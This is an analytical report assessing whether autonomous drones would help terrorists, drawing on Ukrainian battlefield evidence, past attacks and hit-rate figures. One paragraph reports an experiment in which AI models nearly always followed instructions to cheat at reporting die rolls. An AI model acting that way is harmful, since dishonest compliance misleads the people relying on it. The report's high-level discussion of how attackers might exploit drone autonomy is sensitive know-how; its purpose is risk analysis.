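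A drone pilot can see the target and correct the aim until the last moment. In Ukraine the pilot usually has helpers who navigate or get the next drone ready, but one person can manage alone.

An autonomous drone has the same battery as the piloted version, so it flies farther only where the radio link limited the piloted version's range. Its accuracy is the hardest characteristic to estimate, because hardly any attacks on people by autonomous drones are known.

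### What attackers gave up before drones

With the older weapons, an attacker who wants accuracy usually has to accept danger. A gunman can pick out one person in a crowd, but bodyguards can see the gunman too. A mortar crew is much safer but may hit a house next to the target. A roadside bomb can be both deadly and fairly safe for the attacker if the victims use a predictable road, as in 1979, when two such bombs killed 18 British soldiers near Warrenpoint in Northern Ireland. If the target changes route, the attacker has to bring the bomb closer and may have to die in the explosion.

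Attempts to kill national leaders fit this pattern. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* summarises a study of 298 serious attempts worldwide since 1875, excluding any in which the weapon never went off. Only about a fifth succeeded. Guns were the most common and most effective weapon, while bombs were also common but not very effective. The count probably overstates how effective guns are, because it omits gunmen whom guards stopped before they could fire. Even so, most attackers who got close enough to shoot failed.

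Piloted drones largely remove this trade-off because the pilot can follow a moving target from far away. Their main limits are that they carry only small loads and need a link to the pilot.

### Three shells at Downing Street

On 7 February 1991 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) fired three home-made mortar shells at 10 Downing Street, where the British prime minister, John Major, was meeting his war cabinet. The shells came from a van about 250 metres away, according to McManners in *25 Years Ago*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Shells Lobbed At No. 10 Downing Street* (1991) reported the next day that one landed in the back garden and the other two behind the Foreign Office. Nobody died. The newspaper reported two slight injuries, and later accounts give up to four.

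The accounts also disagree about whether the cabinet room's windows broke. The newspaper reported that the explosion shattered them. McManners, who heard the story from Major, writes that the bomb-proof glass buckled inwards but held. Either way, the IRA came close to hitting a whole war cabinet without anyone entering the guarded street, and the attackers got away. Learning on Screen's *IRA attack on Downing Street* (1991) catalogues a recording in which a police spokesman explains how they escaped and asks the public for information about the van.

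250 metres is well within rifle range, but the mortar could fire over the buildings in between. Its aim was poor, and only one of the three shells reached the right garden. A piloted drone might have come closer, although the glass would still have been in the way.

The IRA's other mortar attacks had equally uneven results. In 1985 it killed nine police officers at a station in Newry, the worst loss the Northern Irish police ever suffered. In 1994 it fired twelve rounds at Heathrow Airport over five days and hurt nobody, though the attacks closed parts of the airport. Armed groups could attack from a distance long before they had drones, but they could not count on hitting anyone in particular.

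### Abqaiq in 2006 and 2019

Abqaiq, in eastern Saudi Arabia, has one of the world's most important oil processing plants. In February 2006 al-Qaeda militants tried to drive vehicles full of explosives into it but failed at the gates. Fahd Faraj al-Juwair, who led the group in Saudi Arabia, was dead by the end of the month.

The drones and cruise missiles that halved Saudi oil output on 14 September 2019 flew over the gates, so no attacker had to go near a guard. The damage cost hundreds of millions of dollars to repair, although the state oil company restored production by the end of the month.

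The two attacks aren't a fair test of drones against vehicle bombs. In 2006 a terrorist cell used what it had, whereas the weapons used in 2019 were made by a state. UN investigators rejected the Houthis' claim to have launched them, and Iran denied responsibility. The case shows what long-range weapons can do for a state or a group with a generous sponsor, but it is much weaker evidence of what al-Qaeda's cell could have achieved with shop-bought drones.

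Other attacks on oil and gas sites had mixed results. Two teams with truck bombs attacked oil sites in Yemen in September 2006. They killed one guard, all four attackers died, and neither site suffered notable damage. A Yemeni court later convicted 32 people. But in 2016 the Islamic State got into a gas plant at Taji in Iraq with a car bomb, suicide bombers and gunmen. They killed at least 14 people and set fire to three gas storage tanks, and at least nine of the attackers died. A ground attack on a guarded plant can work if the group is willing to lose that many people.

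Drone attacks can also fail. A drone can fly over a site's gate and guards, but a well-defended site may also have air defences. When drones attacked the Ras Tanura refinery in Saudi Arabia in March 2026, the defenders intercepted them. Falling debris caused a fire but little damage, though the refinery still shut down as a precaution.

None of this required a weapon that selects its own targets, because a processing plant stays in one place and a drone or missile can fly to its known location. Autonomy is more useful against people and vehicles, which move.

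### What software takes over from the pilot

Flying an attack drone takes skill, a working link and somebody's full attention. Software can take over each of these to a different extent.

Russell and Fishman's disagreement about small attacks depends on how much skill it takes to fly a piloted drone, since autonomy helps beginners more if flying is hard. RBC-Ukraine's *Від симулятора до фронту* reports that people can learn to fly a drone in days but need weeks of practice before they can carry out combat missions. Ukrainian operators train for anywhere from two weeks to five or six weeks.

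That mostly supports Russell. Needing a month of practice would discourage someone acting in a rage, but hardly anyone already willing to spend months on a plot. Ukrainian pilots also have to cope with jamming and with soldiers hiding from them, which someone attacking unprepared civilians would not face. But the pilots have instructors and plenty of drones to crash. Someone practising alone might take longer and attract attention, so Fishman's worry about less capable attackers is still partly justified.

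Software has already made parts of the drone pilot's job easier. A soldier quoted in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* says that the AI spots targets from a kilometre away and marks them with a square on the screen, when the pilot may not even see them. In September 2026 AI helped drones to navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but it could not fully replace the operator, according to UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026). Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. An armed group that copied the equipment now common at the front would get a drone that is easier to fly but usually still needs a pilot.

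A drone that needs no live link to a pilot is harder to stop by jamming. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, describes jamming as a cat-and-mouse game in which pilots look for brief gaps in the other side's defences. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War expected AI to help both armies get around jamming and rely less on human pilots, though, as the title indicates, this still seemed some way off in June 2025. Steering a drone through a fibre-optic cable also avoids jamming and takes no AI. Few people outside armies have jammers, so doing without the link matters most to an attacker whose target is a well-protected politician or a military unit.

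Freeing the operator's attention could let a few people launch a large attack. Ware imagines "fly and forget" missions, in which a terrorist launches the weapon and does nothing more. Current systems fall short of that. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes a night operation with three drones running software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. One drone scouted, identified the target and plotted a route, and the others decided exactly when to drop their bombs. The operator did not have to fly the drones, but still set the search area and told them to attack once they had located the target.

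Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that the company's software cuts the team from nine people to three. This is the company's own figure, but a saving of this kind is plausible. He also said that soldiers had used the software in more than 70,000 operations. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* seems to contradict this, arguing that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Much of the difference is probably in the definition of "swarm". RUSI reserves the word for drones that react to new situations as a group, and describes today's technology as one operator with several drones.

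### Who does the preparation

Of the three people left in a Swarmer team, one plans the mission and another navigates. Much of the remaining work is therefore telling the drones what to do, and a mistake in those instructions may be hard to correct later. Unlike a pilot, the owner of a drone that has flown off without a link can't turn it away from a car that turns out to belong to someone else.

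With autonomous weapons, a larger share of the work takes place long before the attack. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting software on 500,000 hours (about 57 years) of drone footage from Ukraine (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). A crude weapon for use against civilians would need far less footage, but somebody would still have to adapt the software, test it and find out when it fails.

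Whether autonomy saves an attacker any effort thus depends on who has done this work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning to fly takes 150 hours, roughly four weeks of full-time training, and each piloted attack then takes one hour. Suppose also that building a reliable autonomous drone takes 2,000 hours and each attack with it takes half an hour. The total effort is equal after n attacks, when:

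150 + n = 2,000 + 0.5n, so n = 3,700

A group that builds its own system would need to carry out 3,700 attacks to save as much effort as it spent on building. An attacker who gets a finished weapon and learns to use it in ten hours saves effort from the first attack. For someone planning one killing, autonomy therefore makes the attack easier only if somebody else has already built the weapon and is willing to hand it over. This conclusion would hold even if the numbers were wrong by a factor of ten.

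### How often attackers die or go to prison

People who open fire in public rarely get away. The FBI's review of active shooter attacks in the United States from 2000 to 2019 covers 345 attackers. Of these, 119 killed themselves, police or bystanders killed another 71, police arrested 150, and five were still at large.

Ordinary murder is much less risky for the killer than attacking a crowd or a guarded person, so a drone could remove less of the danger. Most American murders involve guns, and police have solved about half to three fifths of all murders in recent years. A person who shoots one victim without witnesses already has a fair chance of never facing trial, and may see little reason to switch to a drone.

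Many attackers don't seem to want the danger to themselves removed. About a third of the shooters in the FBI's review killed themselves, so a weapon that let them survive may have had little appeal. But the review covers only people who attacked despite the danger, so it doesn't measure how many others would have attacked if they had expected to live.

Bombs have long let some attackers keep their distance, but not all of them got away. Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, sent or planted bombs for 17 years and killed three people before the FBI arrested him in 1996. The men who bombed the Madrid trains in 2004 left their bombs on board and walked away, but three weeks later seven suspects blew themselves up when police surrounded their flat. Drone attackers face the same kind of investigation. In 2018, after drones with explosives failed to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro,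 his government announced six arrests within a day, though it had political reasons to find culprits quickly.

Distance protects an attacker from being shot on the spot much better than it protects them from being arrested later. Compared with a piloted drone, an autonomous one removes the signal that police could trace and lets the attacker be in another city when it strikes. Autonomy helps attackers more on a battlefield, where each side hunts for the other's pilots.

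### Whether distance makes killing easier

Because researchers can't ethically test whether distance makes people more willing to kill other people, Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, tested it with ladybirds. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) describes how more than 330 students operated a machine that they wrongly believed was grinding up the insects. Some sat in the same room as the machine. Others controlled it over a video link and believed it was elsewhere in California or across the country in Virginia. Each had to kill at least two insects and could then continue or stop.

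Students killed more when the machine was in another room. But those who thought it was thousands of kilometres farther away, in Virginia, behaved much like those who thought it was in California.

A later version of the experiment gave a weaker result. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, analysed data from 205 students. Those in another room killed 4.96 insects on average beyond the compulsory two, compared with 4.37 for those next to the machine, a gap that could easily be chance. The students in the other room felt less bad about the killing, rating their negative feelings 5.06 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.91 for those next to the machine. Students who felt worse also killed fewer insects, so distance might increase killing by reducing those feelings. However, students rated their feelings only after the task, so it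 isn't clear whether the feelings or the killing came first.

The distant students in both experiments could watch through a camera, so their situation was closer to that of an FPV pilot than to that of someone who launches an autonomous drone and goes home. If most of the effect comes from leaving the room, as the comparison between California and Virginia suggests, piloted drones have already weakened this barrier about as much as distance alone can. The experiments also used ladybirds, and most people would feel differently about a human being.

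The evidence from military drone crews concerns how they feel after killing people, and distance does not always protect them from distress. Some crews watch a person for weeks or months, see them eat with their family or play football, and then get the order to kill them. Seth Norrholm, a professor of psychiatry, calls this a "unique intimacy" in Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). His 2023 review of the research concluded that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms than crews of ordinary military aircraft.

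*Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) followed 678,548 soldiers, including 2,856 drone operators. After adjustment for other differences, the operators received a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at a 34% lower rate than other soldiers. They were also 35% less likely to be screened, which could explain part of the gap, and among soldiers who were screened, operators' scores were not significantly different from the others'. An earlier survey of 1,084 Air Force drone operators found that 4.3% had symptoms meeting the criteria for PTSD.

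These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Norrholm compared drone crews with other aircrew, while Nelson and colleagues compared them with soldiers in general. In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) write that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among certain combat troops, but the main figure they cite for operators, 8.2% within 24 months, is below the 10–18% they give for deployed combat troops. They also report more guilt and shame among operators who launch strikes than among those who only watch, which suggests that killing distresses the people who do it even from far away. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to compare the groups again and report by the end of December 2026.

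This research is indirect evidence about the barrier to killing. Crews who suffered afterwards had still carried out their orders, and a terrorist who hates the victims may not react as they did. The research does suggest that watching someone closely can make killing them harder to live with. If so, an autonomous drone could weaken this barrier more than an FPV drone does, because its owner need not watch at all.

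### Leaving the decision to a machine

Handing over a decision may reduce guilt in a way that distance doesn't. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which people could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating a morally sensitive task to a machine than to another person.

People seem much more willing to cheat when they can instruct a machine without spelling out the cheating. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they had a reason to lie. When people made the reports themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine an exact rule for what to report, about 75% were. About half were honest when they chose example data for the machine to learn from, and about 15% were when they only set a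 dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

Applying this to weapons is speculative, because lying for a few cents is very different from murder. If the pattern did hold, it would matter least for assassination, where the attacker has to name or show the victim and can hardly pretend not to have chosen them. It would matter more for an order to attack whoever is in a certain area.

In a further experiment, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. They did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked human helpers to. When told to cheat fully, about half of the humans refused and reported honestly, although they would have earned more by obeying. The AI models nearly always complied unless the researchers added specific prohibitions, and even those usually did not stop all compliance. Armed groups also depend on helpers who can refuse. With an autonomous drone, a group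 would not have to find someone willing to fly the attack, though the group would still need someone willing to prepare the weapon and launch it.

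## What autonomy adds to a drone that a person could fly

A group that can already fly a drone into a truck has most of what an autonomous weapon offers. Autonomy would help it further if its pilots are clumsy, if the radio link breaks, or if it has more drones than its pilots can fly. But most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where broken links are a constant problem, and someone attacking civilians would rarely have that problem.

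### Four jobs that software can take over

The most detailed account of how pilots and software divide the work is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers. Ukrainian companies generally sell separate pieces of software for separate tasks, which a drone maker can add one at a time, rather than a complete artificial pilot.

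| Function | What the software does | Main barrier it lowers | Use in Ukraine by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Keeps the drone on its route when satellite signals fail | Dependence on outside signals | Common on longer-range drones |
| Recognition | Finds and marks vehicles or people in the video | Skill, and the need for constant attention | Common as an aid, less so as the final choice |
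| Terminal guidance | Steers the last stretch to a chosen target | Skill, and dependence on a radio link | Widespread |
| Coordination | Divides routes and timing among several drones | The need for one pilot per drone | Mostly small groups |

Terminal guidance helps so much because the last stretch is the hardest to fly. According to CSIS, the pilot's signal can lag by two or three seconds, jammers often protect the target, and a moving vehicle forces the pilot to predict where it will be. Onboard software avoids the signal delay and doesn't need a link to the pilot.

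Of these functions, only recognition can make a drone an autonomous weapon, and it does so only when nobody has to approve the target.

These functions also shorten training. CSIS reports that people can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while Ukrainian pilots usually train for weeks. It isn't clear how much flying the learners could already do. Someone still has to fly most small attack drones to the target area by hand, so a complete beginner would probably need more than a day.

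### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

Operators at the front told CSIS, a think tank, that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time. According to CSIS, software that guides the drone's final approach raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and a crew then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

Two other figures are close to that. DroneXL (2026) reports a direct-hit rate of over 70% for the Bumblebee, an attack drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Christian Science Monitor reported in November 2024 that a Ukrainian official expected AI-guided drones to reach a hit rate of about 80%.

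| Drone | Hit rate | Who gave the figure | Do they sell the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted, most missions | 10–15% | Front-line operators, to CSIS | No |
| Piloted, highly skilled operator | 30–50% | The same | No |
| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | Military units and companies, to CSIS | Some do |
| Bumblebee with terminal guidance | Over 70% | The maker's sales pamphlet | Yes |
| AI-guided drones, forecast in 2024 | About 80% | A Ukrainian official | No |

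The agreement between these numbers is only limited evidence that they are right. None comes from a published trial of the same drones with and without guidance. The 80% figure was first a prediction. A few months later, interviewees reported much the same number as a result, so some of them may have been repeating what they had heard.

Hits are also hard to count. A seller of targeting software told The Christian Science Monitor that heavy jamming around valuable targets sometimes prevented anyone from confirming a strike by sight. The company had delivered more than 10,000 units and was sure they had destroyed three tanks and hit many supply targets. Guidance matters most when a drone loses its link, but the drone then can't send back a picture of what it hit, so people know least about these attacks.

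The improvement from guidance depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, though its own ranges imply 3.5 to eight times. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, who hits 30–50% of the time, the improvement is only 1.4 to 2.7 times.

Some users doubt even that. Technicians and a captain in Ukraine's National Guard told The New York Times for *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. They may have been comparing them with a good pilot who has a working link, whereas the higher estimates describe ordinary crews under jamming. In an attack the article describes on warehouses near the Russian border, Russian jammers stopped two piloted drones. A crew then sent a Bumblebee, which lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building,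 though it was unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

For terrorism it matters a great deal how much of the improvement comes from beating jammers and how much from replacing a mediocre pilot. A piloted drone's hit rate is roughly

hit rate = share of drones that keep their link × share of those that the pilot then steers onto the target

The published figures don't show how much better than a pilot the software would be in a street without jammers, because they fit both of the following cases, which use invented numbers. In the first, 30% of drones at the front keep their link and pilots hit with half of those, so 15% of all drones hit. Without jamming, the same pilots would hit 50% of the time. Software that hits 75% of the time would then hit 1.5 times as often as pilots, compared with five times as often at the front. In the second, 60% of drones keep their link and pilots hit with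 a quarter of those, which also makes 15%. Without jamming, these pilots would hit 25% of the time, and the software would hit three times as often.

Ukraine has adopted terminal guidance quickly. In 2024, about 0.5% of the drones it bought were AI-enhanced (10,000 of nearly two million). Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. The New York Times reported that one company had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025, but that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use on small drones to 2025 and on longer-range ones to spring 2026, and thinks the technology has largely solved jamming.

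Fibre-optic cables also get around jamming, and they let a person keep flying the drone. Drones with these cables now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). So even on the most heavily jammed front in the world, a large force has mostly chosen drones that people fly by cable.

### How often software chooses the target

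Until recently, fully autonomous drones seemed to be used almost never in the war in Ukraine. In March 2025 CSIS wrote that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, and nine months later The New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports much the same from more than a dozen people in the field. One of them, who develops drones for the National Guard, said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely.

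The evidence from 2026 includes CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U attack drone, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the parts an operator would need to control one, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. This is stronger evidence than a sales pamphlet because it comes from the enemy's engineers and concerns physical parts. The missing control link doesn't prove that the drone chooses its own targets, since a drone sent to fixed coordinates wouldn't need a control link either. The conclusion therefore also depends on observers' reports that V2Us selected targets independently in flight.

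The best Ukrainian candidate is the Hornet, a longer-range drone made by an American company. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in the three months to September 2026 and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet can select its own target once it is in Russian-held territory.

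In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's defence ministry describes how drones of this class work. An operator controls the drone until it reaches a designated area, where software takes over, looks for military equipment, marks a valid target and steers the drone into it. If nobody approves the choice of target, the drone is autonomous under the Geneva description.

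Accounts differ on whether anyone approves the attack. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own description. Perhaps an operator confirms the target when the link works, and the software proceeds without confirmation when the link fails. The share of autonomous attacks would then vary with how effectively Russian forces jammed the link.

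Even if every Hornet chose its own target, such attacks would be a small part of the war. Axe notes that Ukraine makes millions of small FPV drones a year. If that means only two million, Ukraine makes 500,000 every three months, and 10,000 Hornets would equal 2% of that number.

Hornets mainly attack vehicles. The clearest claim about machines hunting people concerns a test near Bakhmut in mid-2024, which became public only in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten small drones reportedly flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met, and they killed two Russian soldiers. *Line Crossed?* describes the test as a one-off. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, which is presumably why experts still said in August that they knew of no confirmed case. Software needs very little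 judgement to follow an order to destroy everything, and an army could give such an order only where it was confident that nobody but the enemy was around.

### Swarms and the number of drones per person

Drone swarms are reported much more often than they are used. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words in the war, because people routinely apply it to large Russian launches of Shahed drones. Companies that sell swarm systems also have a reason to use the word loosely. Fink and Westlake's *NATO Drones* (2026) states that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems, and Alex Fink co-founded Swarmer, which sells one.

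Swarmer's software had flown in more than 82,000 combat missions by October 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025). But an officer quoted by Ukrainska Pravda said that his unit had used the swarm system a little over 100 times. It would take about 800 units as active as his to reach the company's total, so many of those missions probably used only part of the software or a single drone.

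The officer's unit typically sent three drones at once. Other units had sent up to eight, testers had flown 25, and the company was preparing a test with 100. For a crew of three, three drones is one per person, far below the scale of *Slaughterbots*, and eight would be 2.7 per person.

*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group had used one pilot for a raid with five bomber drones, to save manpower. But counting only pilots overstates the savings. RUSI points out that each Ukrainian operator is supported by drivers, engineers and specialists in communications and bomb assembly. A terrorist cell could do without some of these people, but not all.

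The operator's attention also limits how many drones one person can fly. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a cargo delivery system in which drones take off one after another and fly themselves along software-planned routes. The operator watches the whole group and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission. The ministry, which is promoting the technology, says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. If each drone needed three minutes of manual control, one person could bring in twenty drones an hour, one at a time.

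Launching a thousand drones at once therefore requires every function in the table, and recognition has to work well enough that nobody checks the targets. With coordination alone, the drones would have to wait for one person's attention. RUSI says that one operator can now reliably control 100 drones, but this describes what the technology allows rather than how drones are used in practice.

The evidence on Russian swarms is mixed. V2U drones have reportedly flown in groups, recognising each other by painted markings, which CSIS describes as swarm-like. But CSIS found no sign that Kronshtadt, a Russian manufacturer that had promoted swarms since 2021, had ever fielded one. Russia readily tests unfinished weapons in combat, so if Kronshtadt's swarms had worked at all, someone would probably have seen them.

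### From the front to an undefended street

Most of the ways these systems fail involve an enemy trying to make them fail. Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse recognition software, according to Euromaidan Press. Both armies use decoys and camouflage, so developers have to keep retraining their software on new footage. Fog, snow and darkness also cause trouble. Even when the guidance works, the drone may hit a tank in a spot that doesn't destroy it.

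Civilians don't paint their cars to confuse targeting software, and very few own a jammer, so they are easier to attack whether software or a person flies the drone. Ukraine is interested in terminal guidance mainly because it helps against jamming. Against civilians without jammers, it only helps a poor pilot, and people can become tolerable pilots in a few weeks.

A human pilot may even be the better choice for killing a particular person. Somebody who knows the victim can easily find the right car in city traffic, or the right man outside a theatre, but for software this is much harder than following a target already chosen for it. The New York Times watched a test in which a guided drone chased a car around some fields for half an hour, and the driver could not shake it off. But the test took place in daylight, with no power lines or branches in the way, and the drone had only one car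 to follow, which a person had picked out for it.

Fishman, however, argues that terrorists can use software too crude for a respectable army. His argument gets some support from CSIS's report that Russia has kept using and modifying the V2U drone despite civilian casualties. If Russia's army accepts a weapon that makes such mistakes, a group that wants to kill civilians is unlikely to be stricter.

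Both arguments can be right. An attacker on an undefended street may gain little from autonomy, and software good enough for that attacker may also be easy to get. If the gain is close to zero, though, easy access to the software doesn't matter much. Tolerance for errors becomes important only when autonomy also solves a problem the attacker has.

Jamming around a politician is one such problem, but tolerating errors helps little there because the assassin wants to kill one particular person. The other problem is a shortage of pilots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group's pilots can make eight flights before people find shelter, and that half of the flights kill one person each, for four deaths in total. Crude software that succeeds a quarter of the time would need 16 drones to kill as many, and with 100 drones it would kill 25 people. The software would therefore help a group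 with hundreds of drones a lot, but not a group with ten.

Fishman's argument is therefore strongest for an attacker who has many drones and few helpers, and who doesn't care exactly who dies. But sceptics doubt that terrorists could get that many armed drones. For the small attacks that Fishman emphasises, his argument depends on people who can't or won't learn to fly a drone. Such people certainly exist, but nobody knows how many of them would attack if they didn't have to learn.

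### Open models and AI coding agents

Autonomy might still spread to small groups if building it no longer took an engineer. The spread of open-weight models could have that effect. These models are free to download, some can recognise objects in video, and Fishman expects armed groups to use them. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct software from instructions in ordinary language, could also have that effect.

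There is fairly good evidence that people building autonomous drones can use open models instead of starting from nothing. Ukrainian engineers told CSIS that they build on freely available vision software to save time and money, and that they train small models on small datasets instead of developing large ones. Less demanding users would have even less reason to develop their own software from scratch. Russia also adapts Western and Chinese open-weight models for its military, but the ones CSIS names, such as Llama and Qwen, are best known as language models and are not evidence about how drones find targets.

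All of these users had engineers. The Molniya, a cheap attack drone that volunteers designed in garages, is the closest thing to an amateur project in the Russian study. It shows that a small informal team can develop a useful weapon. But the team worked closely with soldiers who could test it, the Russian state paid for mass production, and the first version had only limited autonomy.

The evidence on coding agents is much thinner. Fishman compares programming to violence only by analogy and measures nothing. His comparison may well understate the change, since coding agents have improved a great deal since he wrote most of the article. Kempkey and colleagues, writing in August 2026, are more cautious about what has happened so far. They find that human skill, not knowledge about AI, has passed from war zones to armed groups.

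Neither work tests how much less engineering skill a person now needs to make a drone autonomous. A direct study could give people without technical training a harmless version of the task, such as getting a toy drone to find a coloured ball, and let half of them use a coding agent. Comparing how many in each group succeeded, and how long they took, would provide better evidence than analogies from the software industry.

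It seems very likely that coding agents have made it easier to add autonomy to a drone, because part of the work is ordinary programming. How much easier is uncertain, because much of the rest is physical. One Ukrainian company told CSIS that fitting its targeting kit to a new type of drone can take from several weeks to a month, even though its staff had made the kit and done the job before. A beginner would also crash more drones while finding faults, and would have to test them where nobody could see.

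Copying autonomous drones may be a bigger worry than building them from scratch. Many Ukrainian systems are cheap, and "talented coders anywhere" could copy and modify them, The New York Times warns. Some companies encrypt their software for this reason. CSIS writes that an enemy can imitate a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy protected software. Coding agents might shorten that time as well, though this is also a guess. A group that captured a finished guidance module, or bought one at the modest prices Ukraine pays, could avoid doing the engineering itself.

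### Evidence that autonomy made the difference

Someone will probably eventually carry out a terrorist attack using a drone with AI software on board. The attack alone would be little evidence that autonomy adds risk. If the drone hit a parked car in a street without jammers, a pilot could have done the same. The attack would have depended on autonomy if the drone hit a moving target after losing its control link, if more drones arrived at once than the people involved could have flown, or if the attacker had tried to learn to fly and failed.

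Investigators may have trouble telling these cases apart. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator's logs and no video. Wreckage can still help, as the parts missing from the V2U showed that it was autonomous. Police who recover a drone could publish whether it had a working link and who or what picked the target, which would be more useful than a count of "AI drones".

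A government laboratory with nothing to sell could study the question about skill without waiting for an attack. It could have beginners and experienced pilots fly unarmed drones at dummy targets, with and without terminal guidance, and with and without jamming. The beginners' results without jamming would matter most for terrorism. If beginners hit nearly as often by hand as with the software, that would favour Russell's view of small attacks, and if they mostly missed by hand, it would favour Fishman's.

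## What armed groups have used so far

Armed groups have attacked people with drones for about ten years, and in every well-documented case a person chose the target. Several of these groups held enough land to practise undisturbed, and one flew dozens of drones in a single day. This record shows how attackers behave once they can get a cheap flying weapon, and how much of their killing they still do with guns and bombs, but it is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons.

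### Drone attacks since 2016

In October 2016 a small Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters and wounded two French soldiers in northern Iraq. They had brought it down and were examining it when it exploded. Within months the group was dropping small bombs from consumer quadcopters on Iraqi troops retaking Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, then head of American special operations forces, later described a day when about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. But the advance continued, and Islamic State lost the city in July 2017.

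The table also lists the main cases since then. Where the entry is "pilot", the group used consumer quadcopters or FPV drones. A person normally flies these, though this is seldom stated explicitly in reports.

| Attackers | Place and date | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | Mosul, 2016–17 | Pilot | Killed and wounded soldiers, delayed the Iraqi army |
| Unidentified militants | Russian bases in Syria, January 2018 | Pre-programmed | No casualties from 13 drones |
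| Plotters against President Maduro | Caracas, August 2018 | Pilot | Maduro unhurt, seven soldiers injured |
| Drug cartels | Mexico, 2020 to mid-2023 | Pilot | 605 recorded attacks |
| Iran-backed militia | US base in Jordan, January 2024 | Probably pre-programmed | Three American soldiers killed, more than 40 injured |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) | Syria, late 2024 | Pilot | Helped a ground offensive that overthrew the government |
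| FARC dissidents and the ELN | Colombia, 2024–25 | Pilot | 77 recorded attacks |
| Jihadist groups | Sahel, September 2023 to June 2025 | Pilot | More than 30 recorded attacks |
| Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) | Nigeria, October 2025 | Pilot | Five soldiers killed and a base burned, in attacks that also used ground troops |

The drone attack on the Russian bases comes closest to a fair comparison with an older weapon. On 31 December 2017, less than a week before it, militants fired mortars at Khmeimim, the air base that was the drones' main target. The shells killed two servicemen. The newspaper Kommersant reported that they also destroyed at least seven aircraft, which Russia's defence ministry denied. The 13 drones hurt nobody and did less damage than the mortars, but the attackers were safer because they could launch them from much farther away than a mortar crew could have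 fired. Although the drones flew without a pilot, Russia said its electronic warfare units took control of six and its air defences shot down the rest. Nearly everything known about both attacks comes from Russia, which had reasons to play down its losses.

The attempt to kill Nicolás Maduro is the best example of a failed attack that might have succeeded with better software. Two drones carried explosives towards a military parade where he was speaking. One blew up in the air and the other hit a building. Venezuela's interior minister said that signal-blocking equipment had thrown one of them off course, though the government had an incentive to credit its own bodyguards. If he was right, terminal guidance could have kept that drone flying towards the platform.

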